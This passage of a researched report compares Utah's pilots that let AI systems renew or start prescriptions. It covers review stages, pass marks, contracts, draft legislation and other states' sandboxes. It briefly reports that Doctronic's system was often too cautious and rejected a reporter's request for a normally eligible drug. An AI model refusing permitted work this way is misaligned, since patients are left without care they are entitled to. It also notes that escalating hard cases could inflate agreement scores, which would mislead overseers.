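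Allen also enlisted Bob Wachter, a well-known doctor who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. Wachter doubts that bypassing the physician is riskier than the cursory telehealth visits that regulators already tolerate, but he says the AI tool must first go through "rigorous assessment and certification". Doctronic's system has no public certification of this kind, so Wachter's view supports the idea of AI renewals more than it supports the order in which Utah proceeded.

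Independent Women (2026), an advocacy group that favors the pilot, reports that among polled patients who did not take their medicines as advised, 20% had failed to renew a prescription in time. This figure is more useful than estimates of what non-adherence costs overall, because it concerns late renewals specifically. But it presumably includes people who forgot to renew, and an online service would help them only if they remembered to use it.

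Few accounts from patients are available. A reporter tried the service in Salt Lake City for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and requested a normally eligible drug, but the system rejected the request and transferred the reporter to a video visit. This single case proves little, but it is consistent with the state's finding that the system is often too cautious.

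### What critics and supporters both want

Nearly everyone wants published data. The AMA wants the data to be auditable, and the ACP and Mello want someone other than Doctronic to evaluate the system. Allen and the board's public member defend the pilot largely because it will produce data. The Associated Press reported in July that Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies by the end of 2026.

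They disagree about when the evidence is needed. Bressman wanted it before the first patient used the system, and the ACP wants it before physicians stop approving renewals in advance. Allen would accept gathering it during the phases. The state could adopt the ACP's position without suspending Phase One.

There is also some agreement that the state should have involved the medical board earlier. The board's public member thought his colleagues had overreacted, but he wrote that the state "erred" in leaving them out until the pilot had begun.

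## How do Utah's later medical AI pilots differ from Doctronic's, and have other states followed?

Utah has approved four more medical AI pilots since signing the Doctronic agreement. Legion Health's and August AI's systems renew prescriptions, as Doctronic's does. Nolla Health's system diagnoses acne and starts treatment, and Expect Fitness's plans physical therapy. The state has set stricter terms for some of these pilots than for Doctronic, but it has also let the newer systems do more. No other state appears to have allowed AI to renew prescriptions.

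### The agreements side by side

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy divides the pilots into two kinds in its FAQ. In a renewal pilot, the AI system may only continue a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. In a care pathway pilot, it assesses a new problem and recommends treatment.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | August AI | Nolla Health | Expect Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
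| Task | Renewals | Renewals | Renewals | Diagnosis, first prescriptions and renewals | Assessment, exercises and care plans |
| Patients | People with chronic conditions | People on long-term psychiatric drugs | People with an existing prescription | Adults with mild to moderate acne | Adult women who need pelvic floor or postpartum therapy |
| Drugs | About 190 | Antidepressants and related drugs | Its own list, without controlled substances | Drugs applied to the skin | None |
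| First-stage review | A physician approves each renewal | A physician approves each renewal | A physician approves each renewal | Two physicians approve each prescription | Unclear |
| Published pass mark | None | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% | None in the FAQ | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Unclear |
| Reports to the state | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly and quarterly, and within 24 hours of a serious event | Same as Nolla Health |

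A hard stop is a rule that prevents the system from treating certain patients, such as those who are pregnant. The last three entries for Nolla come from OAIP's general guidance on care pathway pilots, and Nolla's contract may differ in the details.

### Legion Health and August AI

Most Utah counties have a shortage of mental health providers, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the Legion agreement. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* lists 13 drugs in Legion's formulary, including sertraline, fluoxetine and bupropion. The formulary excludes antipsychotics, lithium, benzodiazepines, and drugs that need new lab work or heart monitoring to be renewed safely.

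Legion's system must hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or a pregnancy. These triggers are more specific than the unpublished "safety thresholds" in Doctronic's contract. They also suit the drugs, since antidepressants carry a risk of mania.

Legion's pilot differs most from Doctronic's in its pass mark. A physician reviews each of Legion's first 250 requests in advance, and the agreement rate must exceed 98%, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests afterwards, and the rate must then exceed 99%, which allows at most nine.

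Doctronic's system would have failed this test on the results published in May. The first physician agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals, and counting a second physician's opinion raised the figure only to 97%. The Department of Commerce nevertheless describes the two programs as having "consistent safety standards". Patients in Utah can renew sertraline through either company, although Doctronic has no public pass mark for that drug.

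Legion's first stage also provides more evidence about each drug because its formulary is shorter. If patients requested its 13 drugs equally often, physicians would review about 19 requests for each, compared with about six for each of Doctronic's cardiovascular drugs.

But a high pass mark gives a physician who works for the company a reason to let a doubtful renewal through, because a fifth objection in 250 cases would hold the pilot back. The company could also raise its score by escalating all but the easiest cases, if the score covers only the renewals its system recommends. The state's summary does not define agreement closely enough to rule this out.

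Less is public about August AI, which makes a health companion app and had not started its pilot by 8 October. OAIP says the number of drugs covered by each renewal pilot ranges from about 20 to about 200. It also says every company must meet the benchmarks in its contract before its system can send renewals directly to a pharmacist.

### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

Nolla's pilot allows an AI system to issue initial prescriptions, not just renewals. When Doctronic's system renews lisinopril, a clinician has already examined the patient, made a diagnosis and chosen the drug. Nolla's system does all three itself. It uses photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions, then selects from treatment plans approved in advance. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

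The state has kept the medical risk low in other ways. Nolla may prescribe only mild skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe oral drugs, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. The system must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The age limit excludes most teenagers, the group in which acne is most common.

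A wrong diagnosis is still possible because rosacea can look like acne, and tretinoin may irritate rosacea. But the patient can stop using the cream, and the harm will usually fade. A mistaken renewal of apixaban could cause a fatal hemorrhage. OAIP says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do serious harm that is hard to undo. By that standard, Nolla's first prescriptions are easier to justify than Doctronic's renewals of blood thinners, even though starting a drug is a bigger step than continuing one.

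OAIP's guidance requires two independent physicians licensed in Utah to approve every prescription in the first stage. If Nolla needs both physicians to agree, a second review can only lower the agreement rate, whereas Doctronic's second review could only raise it.

Nolla's pass mark is 95%, compared with 98% for Legion, although Nolla's task is harder. This may be because two physicians must both agree with Nolla's system. If their doubts were unrelated, each would have to agree with the system about 97.5% of the time for both to agree in 95% of cases. There are also several reasonable ways to treat acne, so doctors may reject a sound plan because they prefer another.

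Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, so "independent" may mean only that the physicians review cases separately. The magazine describes the stages differently from OAIP.

| Stage | OAIP's guidance for care pathway pilots | ASCO AI in Oncology's account of Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| One | Two physicians approve every prescription | One physician approves every prescription, for 100 patients |
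| Two | Weekly review afterwards | Daily review afterwards, for 500 patients |
| Three | Monthly review of at least 10% | Weekly review of a sample |

The magazine's account is probably closer to Nolla's schedule, because it gives patient numbers and an end date of 5 October 2027. It is less clear whether one physician or two must approve each early prescription.

The first stage may also include too few cases to meet OAIP's guidance, which expects a company to maintain 95% agreement "across hundreds of cases". Its 100 patients might supply only 100 cases. If physicians agreed with a system 91% of the time in the long run, it would still have about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% in 100 cases by luck. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, which would be just enough to pass.

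Serious events have faster consequences in the care pathway pilots. The company must tell the state within 24 hours about a severe injury, a data breach or a critical system failure. After any such event, a physician must again review every case in advance, so Nolla could not keep issuing prescriptions without prior approval while officials waited for its next monthly report.

Nolla faces the same federal questions as Doctronic. Sara Gerke, the University of Illinois law professor, asked in *ASCO AI in Oncology* whether Nolla's system is a medical device and whether the company had the FDA's permission to market it. Nolla's position may be weaker than Doctronic's because the 2016 exemption for software that advises health professionals does not cover software that analyzes medical images, and Nolla's system relies on photographs.

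### Expect Fitness

Expect Fitness will screen adult women for symptoms online and give them individual exercise and care plans for the pelvic floor, the muscles that support the bladder and womb. The company may offer only conservative physical therapy, without drugs. It had not started by 8 October.

OAIP applies its care pathway guidance to this pilot, but the rules on physician review refer to prescriptions, which Expect Fitness will not issue. A physical therapist would be a more natural reviewer than a physician. The FAQ does not explain how the review rules apply here, though the contract may.

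### Changes in the contract

Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) also corrects some weaknesses in Doctronic's. Doctronic's twelve-month test period began at the signing, but Nolla's twelve months begin when the company makes its system available and notifies OAIP, so Nolla does not lose testing time to preparation.

Nolla's terms of service may not "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" its liability for harm caused by its system's decisions, and Nolla must submit the terms to OAIP for review before launch. This seems to forbid even the cap in Doctronic's revised terms, which limits liability to the company's insurance coverage.

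The most important difference for the medical board is who must approve amendments. OAIP's director can amend Doctronic's proposal after only consulting DOPL, but every party must sign a change to Nolla's. DOPL could therefore refuse if Nolla proposed lighter physician review. The board still has no vote, but it could advise DOPL to refuse.

Nolla may advertise specific products to patients if it labels the ads and discloses any sponsorship. This could be awkward in an app that patients use to get skin treatment.

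### Did the board's objections cause the stricter terms?

The board's April letter to OAIP cannot have led to the first numeric pass marks, because TechRepublic described the Legion agreement on 8 April, twelve days before the letter. Board members had criticized Doctronic's pilot in person on 19 March, but a company and two state offices would probably have needed more than three weeks to negotiate Legion's terms from scratch. Officials may simply have noticed that Doctronic's contract lacked a pass mark.

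There is a stronger case that the board influenced the October agreements. OAIP says that the board raised concerns about supervision of the prescribing pilots and that the two have met to work through them. The board's working group now comments on proposals, and *ASCO AI in Oncology* reported that the board and Nolla had worked together before Nolla launched. Two-physician review and the 24-hour rule both address members' fear that a system could act alone while nobody noticed its mistakes.

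However, OAIP says care pathway pilots need stricter supervision because starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than continuing one. The Legislature also contributed by requiring OAIP, through H.B. 320, to audit pilots regularly from May. The board probably helped shape the newer terms, but no public document links any particular rule to its objections.

The state widened the program despite the board's call to halt it, and officials had considered AI diagnosis before the board sent its letter. In March, OAIP director Zach Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive that some tasks were routine enough for AI to do safely, such as diagnosing pink eye and urinary tract infections.

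### The October announcement

On 5 October the Utah Department of Commerce announced the new pilots together with a healthcare branch of the state's Pro-Human AI Initiative. Tracy Gruber, who heads Utah's Department of Health and Human Services, joined the initiative's task force. That department is not a party to Doctronic's agreement, which state commerce and licensing officials negotiated.

OAIP also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organizations to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The two health systems most likely serve as evaluators, because OAIP says academic health organizations and auditing firms will check companies' claims. It is unclear which pilots each will examine, or whether either will review Doctronic's.

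OAIP says evaluators will assess new proposals before the state approves them and, once a pilot is running, study its decision logs and try to make its safeguards fail.

Both health systems employ clinicians who could judge whether a prescription was sound, which an auditor who only checks a company's arithmetic could not do. But neither health system is a complete outsider. Two University of Utah professors and an Intermountain researcher sit on OAIP's advisory group, according to the state's slides for the medical board. The health systems may also later compete with these companies or buy their products.

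Under Nolla's contract, the evaluators receive individual cases only after the company has removed identifying details. They can judge whether a prescription made sense, but they cannot easily check the patient's hospital records to see whether it caused harm. This restriction hardly matters for acne creams, but it would matter a great deal if the state applied it to apixaban.

### From pilots to a permanent law

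On 24 November OAIP and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft legislation on clinical AI, which the Legislature could consider in 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft sorts systems by what they do before a clinician makes a decision.

| Class in the draft | What the system does | Closest stage of Doctronic's pilot |
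|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | Phase One |
| Directive | Acts before a provider's review, under an approved written protocol | Phase Two |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Phase Three, for renewals outside the sample |

According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft treats a review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician has assessed the system's output for that particular patient before the patient receives it. Checking a sample of renewals a month later would not count. The definition supports the board's view that Phase One and Phase Three differ in kind, although state officials have described both as forms of physician oversight. The draft would also hold the company responsible as a provider and would not shield it from malpractice claims. OAIP calls the language "not set in stone"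 and has asked for comments.

### Have other states followed?

Utah was the first state to let AI renew prescriptions, according to a July story on KSL's website, and it still seems to be the only one as of early December 2026. Several other states have the legal means to do the same.

| State | What it has done |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Created a regulatory sandbox. Doctronic has said that it talked with regulators there. |
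| Texas | Created a sandbox for AI |
| Delaware | Created a sandbox |
| Wyoming | Was preparing a sandbox in January 2026 |
| California | Passed a law against AI that poses as a licensed health professional |

The Utah Department of Commerce's January news release cited Arizona, Texas and Wyoming as evidence that other states were exploring similar approaches. But a sandbox only lets officials relax rules. A company must still apply, and regulators must agree to let its system prescribe. None of the three states is known to have given that approval.

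The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman expects disputes like Utah's in other states. Its *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) points out that Arizona, Delaware and Texas have not settled who oversees clinical AI tools. A state that settled this before its first pilot could avoid an argument like the one between Utah's medical board and OAIP.

No state appears to have specifically banned AI prescription renewals. California has come closest with AB 489, which prohibits AI systems from functioning as licensed health professionals and restricts marketing that suggests clinical expertise, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). The law mainly concerns how companies present their products, so it threatens Doctronic's description of its chatbot as an "AI doctor" more directly than physician-approved renewals.

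States hardly need a special ban on AI prescribing, because their licensing laws already prohibit unlicensed prescribing. An AI system that renewed prescriptions by itself in Idaho or Nevada would need an exception to those laws, as Doctronic's did in Utah. Opponents in most states therefore only have to persuade officials not to grant one, which is why Public Citizen has asked medical boards across the country to oppose these systems.

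Congress could make expansion easier by passing the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. The bill would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, Hooper Lundy & Bookman reported. The waivers might cover some of the device rules that Utah cannot set aside, but companies would still need each state's permission to prescribe. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

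States are moving quickly on AI sandboxes while federal regulation stalls, according to *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026). Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is showing that its tools work, rather than getting permission to use them. His organization has a stake in what Utah finds, since its director of strategy and policy is on OAIP's advisory group.
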